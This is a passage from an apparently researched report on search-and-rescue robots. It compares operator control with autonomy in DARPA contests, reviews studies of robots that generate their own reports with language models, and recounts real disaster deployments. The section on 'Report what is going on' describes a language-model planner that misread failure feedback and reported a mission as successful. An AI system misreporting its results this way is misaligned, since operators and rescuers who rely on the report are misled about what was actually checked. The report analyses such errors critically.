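When the operator was also directing robots, reporting a detection took roughly twice as long, so finding an object sooner did not mean it was reported sooner. On average, the operator looked at a new detection after 1 minute 43 seconds and sent the report 1 minute 41 seconds later. When the operator did not control the robots, these delays averaged 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds.

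The times for the mannequin, which matter most for a rescue, show how this could cancel the head start. All times are in minutes and seconds from the start of the mission.

| Operator and course | With control: detected | With control: operator looked | Without control: detected | Without control: operator looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1, course 1 | 0:43 | 10:58 | 4:19 | 7:02 |
| Operator 2, course 1 | 2:52 | 6:34 | 2:23 | 5:31 |
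| Operator 1, course 2 | 2:23 | 2:47 | 5:51 | 6:58 |
| Operator 2, course 2 | 4:06 | 4:19 | 4:48 | 5:59 |
| Operator 1, course 3 | 3:16 | 5:11 | 3:20 | 4:50 |
| Operator 2, course 3 | 5:53 | 7:28 | 3:58 | 5:17 |
| Average | 3:12 | 6:13 | 4:07 | 5:56 |

With control, the robots detected the mannequin 54 seconds sooner on average, and the operator looked at it 17 seconds later. In the first mission, a robot detected it after 43 seconds, but the operator took more than 10 minutes to open the picture. The robots had detected ten objects by the time that operator sent a first report, after 11 minutes.

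The comparison probably exaggerates how much steering the robots delays the operator's reports. The run with control always came first, so in the second run the operator had already seen pictures of the same objects in the same places and could confirm them faster. Robinson and colleagues also note that the operators were not trying to report quickly. The scoring did not reward them for reporting the mannequin before a coil of rope. Even so, a small change could reduce the delay. The base station could put possible people at the top of the list, or a second person could check finds while the first directs the robots.

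The operators rated the runs in which they could control the robots as significantly more demanding. After watching the robots work alone, they said they trusted them more and would step in less. One operator had expected the robots' chosen paths to leave too little time for the rest of the course, but the robots finished it, and the operator learned that the plan was sound only because intervening was not allowed. Another comment was about an earlier cave run, in which operators who did not trust the autonomy took over and caused robots to roll over, damaging them.

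### What "full autonomy" left to people

Robinson and colleagues call the runs without operator control "full robot autonomy", but the operator still had to confirm every find before it counted. In these runs the operator could accept or reject a detection but could not correct its type or position. The robots needed this check because their permissive detection software relied on a person to remove its false alarms. "Full autonomy" here refers to movement, and the experiment did not measure how well the robots would have reported finds with nobody to check them.

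The radio link also stayed up throughout. Staff had placed relays around the course beforehand because the robots could not yet decide where to drop them. The operator in the second run of each pair had therefore given up the controls but could still follow the mission and receive pictures within about a minute. In the east wing, the operator lost the controls and the pictures at the same moment. If radio contact had been patchy, the robots would have had to drive back towards the base to upload their finds. They were able to do this, but the missions did not measure how much time it would add.

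A safety observer also walked behind each robot with an emergency stop. After a safety stop, the robot stayed where it was for the rest of the run, so the observers protected the hardware but did not help the robot complete its mission. The paper reports a lower rate of safety events with operator control, but this is based on two events against three. In the runs without operator control, one robot entered an area that should have been closed off. Staff stopped it, fixed the barrier and let it continue, but no one would have been there to do this inside a damaged building.

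Finally, both operators were experts with about 100 such runs behind them, and it is hard to say which way this skews the result. A firefighter with a day's training would probably get less out of the controls and might do more damage by taking over at the wrong moment, but could also be slower to tell a backpack from a shadow, which would hurt both kinds of mission. The fixed order matters less for the number of objects found, because operators who could not steer in the second run could not use what they had learned about the course in the first. However, any wear on the robots would have put the runs without control at a disadvantage.

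### A contest in which nobody may check the finds

DARPA's next contest, the Triage Challenge, reversed the division of labour between people and software. In the challenge, which ended in November 2026, drones and ground robots looked for casualties, played by actors and mannequins, and judged how urgently each needed help. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) allowed people to steer for part of the time but required the software to do all of the judging. No team member could mark an area of interest, take a photograph, or confirm or reject what the system proposed, and the supervisor could not send a report by hand.

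One of the tests lasted 15 minutes and measured search alone. Teams earned more points for casualties their systems located sooner and lost points for each false alarm. The permissive setting that worked for CSIRO's robots would lose points here, because no person would be there to discard the mistakes. To qualify for the prize in this test, a team had to find at least 60% of the casualties and let its robots navigate by themselves at least 60% of the time. DARPA counted time as human control whenever someone came within 4 feet of the base station or touched the table that held the controllers, so an operator could not secretly steer a robot and have that time counted as autonomous.

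At a 60% threshold, a team could miss four casualties in ten and still be eligible, so meeting the threshold would be a poor basis for declaring a building clear.

The best four teams could advance to courses where medics treated the casualties, if their systems had also run autonomously for at least 60% of each qualifying run. The medics carried phones that showed where each casualty was, whether the case was urgent, and whether the person was bleeding severely or struggling to breathe. The medics had to use reports that no colleague had checked to decide where to go, which is closer to the incident commander's position than anything in the Subterranean Challenge. Half of the score on these courses depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and sorted the casualties. Another 20% depended on how many severely injured people the medics treated in time, and the remaining 30%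 on choosing the right people to evacuate.

The final of the DARPA Triage Challenge simulated the aftermath of a tornado at an open-air market. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) reports 54 casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, others in cars, on the ground or walking about asking for help. The University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots.

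The score combines several abilities, so the team that finds the most casualties does not necessarily win. The University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* reports that RoboScout received the award for finding the most casualties in the earlier 2025 round but came second overall. The research organisation Battelle came first. To decide whether to trust such a system with a building search, an incident commander would need to know how many casualties it missed and how many of its reports were false, which a ranking does not show.

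The setting also differs from a search behind a cordon. The rules describe the courses as mainly outdoors, and the medics could walk up to a casualty and check. More wrong reports are tolerable when a medic can check each one with a minute's walk than when a crew has to cross a gas-filled corridor to do so.

### The dispute over a continuous link

A robot can search out of contact and deliver useful finds, as long as it gets back into range before the finds lose their value. MARBLE's robots were built to keep working through gaps in contact and took third place, and CSIRO's could return to upload what they had stored. Schneider and Wildermuth's demand for a continuous link, whatever the robot's autonomy, is therefore too strong for searching.

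The contests don't show that a robot can work without any link to its operator, though. A find scored nothing until it was reported to the base, and both teams used relays to extend their networks. CSIRO's twelve missions had relays already in place, so they provide no evidence about working out of contact. The operators in those missions steered for only about 2 minutes per mission and spent far longer setting goals, which are short messages. This suggests that an operator who could reach the robot for a few seconds every five minutes might pass on most of what a good operator contributes, including the tip about the man in room 12. Such an operator could not have helped robots through the narrow gap on the second course, where someone had to steer at the right moment.

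Schneider and Wildermuth list a continuous communication link as a requirement for rescue, alongside delivering water and moving debris. For search, they ask for a robot that makes its own map and identifies hidden casualties by itself. They also want the operator to be able to talk with a trapped person well enough for a basic diagnosis, and a stored report cannot replace that conversation. A robot could therefore find a trapped person without a link, but someone would have to restore one, for example with a relay, before a paramedic could ask the person where it hurts.

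Some robots have to end their search when they lose the link. According to the Triage Challenge rules, a drone flying indoors is likely to lose contact, and the usual automatic response of flying back to the launch point makes a crash much more likely there. Teams were told to have small drones land in place instead, and a drone that had landed could not take off again during the run. Any data it had not yet transmitted would stay inside with it. A ground robot that loses contact can stop safely and then decide whether to continue.

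Public agencies continue to invest in the radio link between operator and robot. *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (Newsroom America, October 2026) describes a field assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security in El Paso, Texas. Emergency crews tried a remotely controlled four-legged robot and radios that relay one another's signals. A programme manager gave unreliable coverage deep inside buildings as one reason for the work. The assessment shows what crews want to buy, but not whether a search would fail without the link.

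The standard tests for rescue robots are also designed mainly for teleoperated machines. NIST, the US standards institute, has developed a series of them, which the standards body ASTM International publishes. Two of these, E2854 for direct line of sight and E2855 for range around an obstruction, measure how far from its operator a teleoperated robot can still manoeuvre and inspect things. ASTM's tests of how robots cross difficult ground can also be used to evaluate autonomous behaviour, but only as an aid to a remote operator who controls most functions. The range tests help a fire brigade choose between two radios or work out how many relays a building needs, but they don't measure whether a robot can drive out of range, search several rooms and return with a correct report. To test that ability, a brigade could hide a few heated mannequins beyond the point where the radio link fails,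 then record how many the robot reports correctly when it returns and how long the operator had to wait.

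## Tests of robots that write their own reports

In the Subterranean Challenge, a person looked at each picture before reporting a find. A robot that searches out of contact and returns with a finished report has to decide by itself what the pictures show. Several teams built systems for this in 2025 and 2026. Many used a vision-language model, a program trained on pictures and text that can describe a scene or answer questions about it. Such models write fluently even when they are wrong, and few tests of these systems measured whether the reports were true.

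### From a warm shape to a sentence

Hughes, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models*, describe a system their University of Pennsylvania team built for the DARPA Triage Challenge, which handles every step from camera image to report. A detector on a drone draws a box around anything that looks like a person. The software projects a line from the camera through the centre of the box and stores the point where it meets the ground as the casualty's position. A ground robot then drives there, locates the person again with a laser scanner, and records vital signs and pictures. A vision-language model identifies injuries and describes the person so that rescuers can recognise them. Responders see an icon on a phone map, coloured by severity, and can open the full record with a picture. If the radio link is down,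 the robot keeps the record and sends it once the connection is strong, through another robot if necessary.

Suppose the robot in the east wing had used a similar chain on the warm shape in room 10.

| Step | What the robot stores | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | "Person", score 0.41 | A plastic sheet is fluttering over a hot pipe |
| Position | Under the table in room 10 | The distance is wrong, and the person is in room 11 |
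| Second check | The model answers that the picture shows a person | It judged the same blurred picture as the detector |
| Urgency | High, because the person is on the floor | The person is sheltering there, unhurt |
| Message | "An adult is trapped under the table in room 10 and needs urgent help" | The score, the time and the doubt have gone |

The sensors recorded only heat and movement. "Adult" came from the model's description, "trapped" from the table above the shape, and "urgent" from a rule about people on floors. The second check is especially likely to miss a wrong position, because it uses the picture and ignores the map. The crew can therefore go to the wrong room even when the model is right that the picture shows a person.

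Robots can also miscount casualties. The Pennsylvania software treats a new detection within 2 metres of an earlier one as the same casualty. This stops one person from appearing on the map more than once, but the software may also record two people lying side by side as one. If rubble covers the second person, the crew may leave with the first without ever discovering the mistake.

### Two victims in a hundred rooms

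Suppose a detector catches 90% of victims and raises a false alarm in 5% of empty rooms. A robot uses it in a building of 100 rooms, two of which hold one victim each. On average, it reports 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 real victims and raises 0.05 × 98 = 4.9 false alarms. Only 27% of its victim reports are right, because so many of the rooms are empty.

A second check can raise the share of reports that are correct. If a vision-language model passes 90% of the real victims and rejects 80% of the false alarms, 1.62 true and 0.98 false reports remain, so 62% are correct. But the chance of missing at least one of the two victims rises from 19% to 34%. The calculation assumes that the detector and the model make unrelated mistakes. If both use the same picture, the model may well make the same mistake as a detector that mistakes a sheet for a victim. A check that removed only 20% of the false alarms would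 leave 29% of the reports correct and still miss as many victims.

The reliability of a "nobody found" entry also depends on the base rate. In this building, a room with no detection has about a 0.2% chance of holding a victim. Room 12 in the east wing is different because a witness thought a man had gone there. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the witness is right. If the robot searches the whole room with this detector and finds nobody, the chance that the man is there falls to about 10%. If the robot looks only from the doorway and shelves hide half the floor, it would detect him only 45% of the time, so finding nobody lowers the chance only to 37%.

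### Rejected sites and unreached sites

Moving closer gives the robot a new picture to check. *HEROIC* (Chauhan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method based on this for a drone and a legged robot. The detector needs a target to be at least 30 pixels tall in the image. With the camera used, a standing person appears tall enough within 13.8 metres, but someone in rubble with 30% of the body visible does so only within 4.2 metres. For detections more than 10 metres away, the typical position error was 10 to 18 metres. The direction was more reliable, so each robot stores a sighting as a line in that direction and accepts a position only where lines from at least two places, 5 metres or more apart, cross.

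Before a robot announces a victim, it must approach the person, detect them again from at least two places, and pass a picture it has taken to a vision-language model that can reject the find. If it then spends 30 seconds at the spot, turns to face the target twice and detects nothing new nearby, it withdraws the find and broadcasts a message tagged NOT FOUND. Both robots then avoid the site. If a robot cannot get within 4 metres, it sends UNREACHED instead, and the site stays open for inspection.

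An operator could use the same distinction. Room 13 would be UNREACHED because its door did not open. Room 12 fits neither tag well because the robot came close but could not see the floor. The operator would need a third tag for a blocked view. A NOT FOUND message also rules out an area around the rejected spot, which the paper calls a 6-metre footprint. In an office, that area could include part of the next room.

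HEROIC treats a view with no detection as weak evidence that no victim is there. It assumes a 60% chance of detecting a victim at close range, so each look without a detection multiplies the odds that someone is there by 0.4. Starting from even odds, one such look leaves a 29% chance and three leave 6%. This calculation is valid only if the looks are independent, and three frames taken from the same doorway are not independent.

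In 158 simulated missions across six kinds of scene, the robots reached the victim 84% of the time on average, compared with 35% to 54% for five other search strategies. In a collapsed warehouse, they succeeded 82% of the time, and none of the other strategies exceeded 21%. A back-and-forth sweep found a hiker under dense trees slightly more often than they did, 76% of the time compared with 72%. All the strategies used the same detector and the same checks, so these results mainly show how well the robots chose where to go.

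In a simpler simulation with 300 missions per scene type, success in collapsed houses fell from 82% to 8% without the rules for confirming a victim, because the robots kept declaring that they had reached victims who were not there.

### Full coverage with half the objects missing

Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, sent a real four-legged robot on 11 outdoor missions at a littered roadside, a row of storage tanks and a partly collapsed building. The robot ran without human intervention for 97.6% of mission time and covered an average of 98.7% of the accessible ground. At the collapsed building, it covered all the accessible ground in all three missions but found only 6 of 12 objects. In one mission there it found 1 of 4 objects, and in another it mistook rubble for a human.

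The coverage figure leaves out ground the robot could not walk on. At the collapsed building, the robot could walk on only about half of the search area. "100% covered" would be correct by the paper's definition, but an incident commander could easily take it to mean the whole site.

The software also marks ground as checked without accounting for how often the robot's detector misses things. Before a mission, someone sets the size of object to look for, and the software calculates how far away such an object should be visible. On the road, with the object radius set to 0.2 metres, the robot found all eight objects. With the radius set to 1.2 metres, it finished 23% sooner and reached the same coverage, but found only four. A rescue team that set the robot to look for adults would face the same trade-off if a child was missing.

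An object's size is also a poor guide to whether a detector will find it. The software detected 40-centimetre hazard plates in at most 25% of frames, but smaller bottles in up to 52%. Kafkasyali and colleagues say their size rule ignores factors such as contrast, lighting and transparency, and they want detectors with a measured miss rate. Their map does distinguish between ground with signs of a hazard, ground with enough evidence that there is none, and ground where the evidence is inconclusive, which is where Room 12 belongs.

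Finishing a route is even weaker evidence that a robot has searched a room. In *FireGround*, Zu, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate house fires in which AI models direct firefighting robots. A robot sent to explore a room follows a path along its walls and skips points it cannot reach. The researchers warn that completing the route "does not guarantee exhaustive visual coverage". Even the paper's exploration score counts objects that the detector missed, provided they were visible to the camera.

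In the task that combined firefighting, rescue and teamwork, with camera pictures as input, DeepSeek V4 Flash S2's robots had the highest exploration score of the five models tested, 81%, but brought no civilians to safety. GPT-6.1 Terra's robots scored 77% for exploration and brought out 67% of the civilians.

Reporting that a command was completed can mislead in the same way, since a robot can finish spraying while the fire is still burning. In the paper's worked example, the robot notes that it has seen a civilian, plans to approach and has not confirmed an evacuation. A report to rescuers should separate observations, plans and results in this way.

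### Urgency, tone and recipients

A robot can identify a hazard correctly and still report it in the wrong tone or to the wrong people. *See Something, Say Something* (Oza, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a knife, which needs at most a calm remark in a kitchen where someone is cooking, but calls for an alarm and an email to the authorities in a public corridor. The paper's patrol robot captions its camera picture, and a language model assesses how severe the hazard is, how soon it could do harm and who could deal with it. The model gives a risk score from 0 to 10. Low scores produce a message to people nearby, medium scores also alert remote responders, and high scores add a coordination system.

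Oza and colleagues ran the robot more than 60 times in corridors and a kitchen. It identified hazards correctly 80% of the time, against 70% for a version that judged risk only by the type of object. If each version had 60 runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The tone and type of message matched what the researchers expected in 82% of cases, and every message went to the intended recipients. The researchers concede that a simple rule, such as low risk in kitchens and high risk in corridors, would have been a stronger baseline. They also report 82% trust among participants, who watched as bystanders and did not have to act on any message.

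Two of the design choices would cause problems in a cordoned-off building. The robot reports low-risk findings only to people nearby, and an evacuated building has none. An empty room would probably get a low score, but the incident commander needs to know about it. The language model also runs on remote servers, which the robot cannot reach without a connection. If the analysis takes too long, the robot sends a prepared alert based on the last risk level it had, so it could report a person on the floor at the risk level it had given a bin bag.

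### "Report what is going on"

In some missions, a language model decides what to report. In *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (2025), Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues gave robot teams missions such as going to an office building after reports of an emergency, with the instruction "Report what is going on". The model breaks the mission into tasks, and other software checks that each is physically possible and assigns it to a suitable robot. The robots' discoveries go into a shared map, and the model revises the tasks until it can write a final answer.

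In 24 simulated missions of three kinds, the system's success rates were 100%, 75% and 100%, compared with 37.5%, 37.5% and 50% for an earlier planner based on language models. With real robots in an office park, it succeeded in 14 of 16 missions. In one failed mission, a robot could not complete its task and the feedback recorded this correctly, but the model misinterpreted the feedback and reported success. The feasibility check could not catch this error because it examines plans, not final answers.

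An operator who read only that answer would have no reason to doubt it. A small program could prevent the simplest cases by blocking the word "searched" for any room where the log shows a failed search. The answer format also needs a field for places the robots left unchecked, since it has only one free-text field for the result.

The summary of a long report can leave out something the robot found. *Keeping it Local, Tiny and Real* (Schuler, Dewald and Graf, 2025) describes software that writes reports using only the robot's own computer, which would suit a robot without a link to its operator. A small vision-language model describes each five-second clip of video. For the summary, the software groups similar descriptions, picks one at random from each group and prints it with the image that fits it best. But "a room with desks" and "a room with desks and a hand" might end up in the same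 group, and the random choice could leave out the hand. The full list of descriptions, later in the report, would still mention it.

Schuler and colleagues tested the method on 234 minutes of real recordings from a university campus and a city. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with human grouping was 0.62 inside the campus buildings and 0.48 in the city. They did not test whether the descriptions were accurate in this study, but in their earlier study of the same recordings, the indoor descriptions were the least accurate.

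### What the tests counted as success

| System | Tested on | What counted as success | Did anyone check whether the reports were true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and colleagues | Simulation | Both robots stay near the victim for 10 seconds, within a 15-minute limit | No |
| Kafkasyali and colleagues | Real robot outdoors | Ground covered, objects found | Partly: objects found and false detections |
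| Zu and colleagues | Simulation | Property saved, civilians protected and evacuated | No |
| Oza and colleagues | Real robot indoors | Right hazard, tone and recipients | Partly: type of hazard |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Simulation and real robots | Robots in the right places, required information gathered | Not separately |
| Schuler and colleagues | Real recordings | Descriptions grouped as a person would group them | No |
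| Hughes and colleagues | Real robots in mock disasters | Correct assessments of casualties | Yes, through DARPA's scoring |

A robot team can do well on most of these measures and still send false reports. If HEROIC's robots wrongly rejected a site but later reached the victim in time, the mission would still count as a full success. In a real rescue, the operator might already have sent the crew elsewhere because of the false report.

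The Triage Challenge comes closest to grading the report itself. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes runs of up to 30 minutes in which robots earned points for each accurate finding they reported about a casualty. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) gives the points for severe bleeding in field tests with 20 casualties: 4 for a correct answer given while treatment could still prevent death, 2 for a correct answer later, and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer therefore scored the same as a missing one, so a system that could not tell whether someone was bleeding did best to guess. A rule that scored "unknown" higher than a wrong answer would serve medics better.

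### Evidence the operator can check

A robot can attach a confidence figure to each find, but the detector's raw score is a poor measure of confidence. SAFARI's detector gave scores below 0.6 even to well-lit objects in plain view, so the team accepted anything above 0.12. The scores also varied between types of object, so 0.4 might be strong evidence for one type and weak evidence for another. To turn scores into probabilities, developers have to check them against results and adjust them until about 70% of the reports marked "70%" are right. Even then, the probabilities hold only for similar buildings. The detector in the 100-room example is right in 27% of its victim reports when two rooms hold a victim each, but in 82% when 20 rooms do.

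With a picture of the find, the operator can judge it for themselves and might recognize the fluttering sheet in seconds. But the robot won't send a picture of a victim it misses, so it should also include one for every room it reports as empty. A photograph from the doorway of room 12 would show the fallen shelves. The robot should still send the text first if the link is weak.

Marks on a picture help the operator find what the robot noticed, but may draw attention away from everything else. *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (Eskandari, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a vision-language model marked possible hazards in a virtual-reality view of the scene. Participants preferred this view to one without marks and found it clear and useful. Their preference doesn't show that they would notice a hazard the model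 missed.

A log can help the operator catch misses if it includes the sightings the robot rejected. Suppose the second check had rejected a faint shape behind the shelves in room 12. The operator knows about the missing man and might judge the shape differently, since the robot did not have this information. The log has to keep the original picture, because a written description would repeat the model's mistake.

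An operator with a crew waiting won't look through 93 pictures of supposedly empty rooms, but could start with the rooms where the robot saw the least of the floor and any room a witness has named.

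## Records from real disasters

In the real deployments described below, no robot searched an interior unsupervised and came back with a report. In almost all of them, a person steered the robot the whole time. The nearest exception is a drone that took panoramic pictures by itself in a burnt-out factory in Berlin in 2021, while two pilots stood ready to fly it out. *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics* (Delmerico, Mintchev and colleagues, 2019) likewise mentions many deployments in which people steered the robots or the robots had partial autonomy. An unsupervised search may have happened without being published, but it is clearly not normal practice.

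The table lists the main deployments with a known outcome.

| Deployment | Control and link | What failed | What the robots contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center, 2001 | Remote control, mostly by cable | The one radio-controlled robot lost contact; viewers missed remains | Views up to 20 metres into the rubble |
| Cologne archive, 2009 | Remote control at close range or by cable | No suitable gaps, no safe place for an operator | Nothing; neither robot went in |
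| Fukushima Daiichi, unit 2, 2011 | Remote control by cable | The robot got stuck on the third floor | Radiation and temperature readings |
| Berlin factory, 2021 | Remote control by radio, automatic panoramas | Some roof openings were too narrow | Pictures for the police |
| Essen flats, 2022 | Remote control by radio, assistance software over Wi-Fi | Wi-Fi was too weak about 30% of the time | 3D models and pictures of four flats |
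| New York garage, 2023 | Remote control by radio | No failure reported | Video from inside |
| German chemical plant, 2024 | Remote control by radio through two repeaters | The indoor drone had no signal; the autonomy software stayed behind | An opened valve |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Remote control by cable | Unspecified equipment failures | Views into collapsed buildings |

### Eight voids at the World Trade Center

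Robin Murphy, a roboticist, led one of the four robot teams at the World Trade Center. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) reports that rescuers called the robots out eight times between 11 and 21 September 2001 and used them on four of those calls, to look into eight voids. The average search lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds. In one 12-hour shift, the robots searched for 13 minutes, and their operators spent most of the remaining time waiting. The robots got 5 to 20 metres into the rubble, while a camera on a pole could see only about 2 metres in.

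Researchers had more advanced software than rescuers could use. A year earlier, at a fire training site, developers had demonstrated a program that pointed out skin colour, heat and movement. It ran on an older robot, and they could not easily move it to the newer model that the manufacturer brought to New York. A mapping program needed a laser scanner too big for the shoebox-sized robots that fitted into the voids. None of the robots on the rubble pile had a connection that would have let a computer steer it.

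The team chose its only radio-controlled robot for a tunnel because it was the fastest and cranes were due to start work there in 20 minutes. On its way back, 9 to 12 metres from the entrance, the robot permanently lost contact. The team pulled on its safety rope, which broke. In *What Roboticists Learned From 9/11 Search and Rescue Efforts*, Smith attributes the lost contact to antennas that had touched a steel bar and short-circuited. A robot able to retrace its path might have driven out, but this one had little to navigate by because the rough ground quickly made its distance readings useless.

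One video image from inside a hollow steel beam showed three sets of human remains. Numerous rescuers watched the footage at the site, some of it repeatedly, but recognised only a torso. Fire and rescue staff in Florida noticed the other two, a head and a hand, when they reviewed the tapes later. The mistake came to light only because somebody had kept the recording. The camera and the link had worked, and Murphy suspects that exhaustion made the rescuers worse at spotting remains. Live supervision therefore does not guarantee that a report of "nobody found" is true.

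### Robots that waited in Cologne

On 3 March 2009, Cologne's city archive and two neighbouring houses collapsed into the excavation for a new underground line. In *Rescue Robots at the Collapse of the Municipal Archive of Cologne City*, Linder, Tretyakov and colleagues explain why their international team never sent in the two robots it had ready. A tracked robot with a 90-metre cable was too big for the few gaps in the rubble. The other, a crawling camera less than 3 centimetres thick, would have fitted some of them, but it reached only 8 metres and its operator would have had to stand beside the gap, where the debris could slide.

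The robots also came late in the search procedure. After workers removed a layer of rubble, two dogs searched the new surface. If a dog had indicated a living person, rescuers would have checked with a radar that detects heartbeats, then sent in a robot to see how the person was and how best to dig. The dogs found nobody alive, so rescuers never reached that step. Two residents of one of the houses died.

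In the east wing, the robot looks first, and its report determines where people go. In Cologne, it would have been used to answer a narrower question about a person others had already found, and more autonomy would have made little difference. Linder and colleagues wanted a robot that could climb over barriers while people steered it from a safe distance. They suggest that the tracked robot could carry the crawling camera to a gap, power it and relay its pictures.

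### Readings that left the building before the robot could

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, radiation kept people out. On 20 October 2011, operators used a cable connection to steer a tracked robot called Quince into the unit 2 reactor building. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Quince measured radiation ranging from 9 millisieverts an hour on the first floor to 40 on the third. Half an hour at the higher level would give a worker 20 millisieverts, the usual yearly limit averaged over five years.

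Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor* reports that Quince stopped on the third floor on its way out and that its operators later lost communication with it. Modern Power Systems' *Fukushima unit 2 undergoes survey by robot* adds that Quince had snagged, which fits the usual explanation that the cable caught and broke. The operators abandoned Quince, and some months later another robot climbed to the fifth floor and measured 220 millisieverts an hour near the reactor well.

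TEPCO, the plant's owner, published the first robot's readings in *Result of Airborne Radiation and Temperature of 1st to 5th floor* (2011) the day after the robot got stuck. It had the readings because the robot sent them over its cable while it was still moving. If the robot had stored them until its return, they would have stayed on the third floor with it. This is the strongest case in these records for sending each finding as early as possible, even over a link that will not last.

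Cables can also be damaged outside the building. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* describes how a technician from outside the robot team drove a truck over a tether and nearly cut a robot off from its operators.

### Surfside, New York and La Guaira

Murphy gave an interview a week after a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in June 2021, published as Robohub's *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies used* (2021). Rescuers were flying drones outside the building, and a manufacturer was sending tracked robots with operators, but the interview came too early to show what those robots achieved. Murphy said that no search and rescue team had yet found a living person with a ground robot. She said the field was at about its 2001 level and blamed the finances, because building collapses are rare and a ground robot costs $50,000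 to $150,000, while a drone can cost as little as $1,000.

In April 2023 a parking garage collapsed in Lower Manhattan. The fire department withdrew its people because the rest of the structure was unstable, and sent in a remote-controlled four-legged robot. Its video gave the crews a first view of the interior, and they then flew drones inside. As in the east wing, people were ordered out and a machine went in, but in Manhattan the operators could watch throughout.

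The most recent case followed two earthquakes that struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026. *'Snakebots' assist Venezuelan earthquake victims* (Stepler, 2026) recounts that Beatriz Gonzalez, a Venezuelan living in Atlanta, asked the AI system Grok who could help, and it directed her to an article about a snake-like robot from Carnegie Mellon University. She wrote to Howie Choset, the professor in charge, and within 24 hours his team was in Miami waiting for a flight. *Carnegie Mellon Snake Robot Used in Search for Mexico Quake Survivors* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2017) describes an earlier mission in Mexico City, where the robot made two passes through a collapsed apartment building and found no survivors.

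The team searched several sites in the coastal city of La Guaira between 30 June and 3 July. The robot had a cable, and a person steered it much like a video game. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* describes team member Darwin Mick driving it from a distance while rescue workers and civilians looked at its pictures. Mick also repaired it between searches. The robot found no survivors, although rescuers overall brought out nearly 6,500 people after the earthquakes.

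Carnegie Mellon University counts the robot's searches that found nobody as a contribution, because they showed crews where nobody was trapped and reassured families, but these searches help only if the places were really empty. A snake robot's camera points forwards through a narrow gap, and the New York tapes show how much people can overlook in such pictures. The university gives no figures for how much of each site the robot covered and doesn't say whether anyone later dug there to check.

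### Ten minutes to the valve

A robot most clearly changed the outcome at the German chemical plant, where people controlled its every movement. The explosive gas was found two weeks after the fire. To make it safe, the plant's crisis team wanted to let an inert gas into the damaged reactor, which required turning a valve by at least 45 degrees. The risk of an explosion kept people 200 metres away, and the robot itself could have set off the reactor by knocking it or dropping a tool.

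Lichtenfeld and colleagues chose a tracked robot small enough to carry up the narrow stairwell. They practised in another building on a similar valve, 1.5 metres above the floor. The robot could reach the lever only by raising itself on its flippers, at the risk of tipping over. The company's locksmiths therefore made an extension for the arm with a loop of stiff metal rope at the end. The loop can pull the lever even if the operator is slightly off, whereas a rigid gripper has to grip the lever at the right point and follow the right curve. The team marked the tool with yellow tape to make it visible in the dark, and fastened it firmly to the gripper.

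The operators worked outside the safety radius, with video from three cameras and a drawing of the robot's joints. They steered around debris and under metal hanging from the ceiling, and took about 10 minutes to cover a short distance. A member of the plant's crisis team sat with them, recognised the reactor in the pictures and helped pick the right valve. After the loop had pulled the lever, a drone outside the building filmed a flow meter, which showed that gas was moving. This gave the team evidence of success that did not come from the robot, which an operator who reads "nobody found" rarely has.

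Lichtenfeld and colleagues think their own navigation software would have been particularly useful here, because everybody already knew where the reactor was. The operators could have set a destination and watched the surroundings instead of steering. But the team had left the software and its sensor box behind. Besides the reasons given in the first section, the team points out that research software is not guaranteed to work reliably, and that a fault can damage the robot or the site. Next to this reactor, a small steering error could have caused the explosion that the mission was meant to prevent. The team probably would not have let the robot drive itself there even with a perfect link.

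### Autonomy that disappeared with the Wi-Fi

A fire in Essen two years earlier supports that doubt. A large block of flats burned in February 2022, and the authorities banned entry. Nobody was missing according to the list of occupants, and the police wanted to know why the fire had spread so fast. *Lessons from robot-assisted disaster response deployments*, by Surmann, Daun and colleagues, describes how some of the same researchers sent in the same model of robot, this time with its research software. The robot mapped four flats in 3D. Staff kept it in sight for most of its time on the first floor, and a drone outside kept it in view on the second.

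The robot processed its sensor data on board, but the operator needed Wi-Fi to see the 3D map and control the assistance functions. Wi-Fi was good enough for this about 70% of the time inside the building. The manufacturer's radio was stronger, so during the gaps the operator could still steer, but without the assistance functions. The team never switched on autonomous driving to a chosen point because it did not trust the control system on loose ground.

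In the models described earlier, autonomy takes over when the link fails, but in Essen the autonomous functions depended on Wi-Fi and failed first, so the operator continued by hand. At the chemical plant, the same dependence was one reason the team ruled out using the software. These systems are designed to help an operator who is watching. A robot built to work out of contact would have to keep mapping and saving data after the link fails. Lichtenfeld and colleagues propose something close to this, a sensor module cheap enough to lose that would record the interior even if it could not send anything during the mission.

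Slowness is another obstacle. On the first day in Essen, a pilot flew a small drone with an all-round camera through five flats in 4 minutes 30 seconds. The tracked robot took about 45 minutes for each flat on the first floor. The comparison is unfair because the robot was making detailed models for fire investigators, but an incident commander looking for missing people would probably still ask for the pilot first.

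In the Berlin factory, where highly toxic cyanide lay among the debris, a pilot flew a drone through a hatch in the roof to help the police investigate the fire. The drone operated automatically only while it took panoramas. Its camera could not look up, so a second drone hovered over the hatch to give the pilot a view for the flight out.

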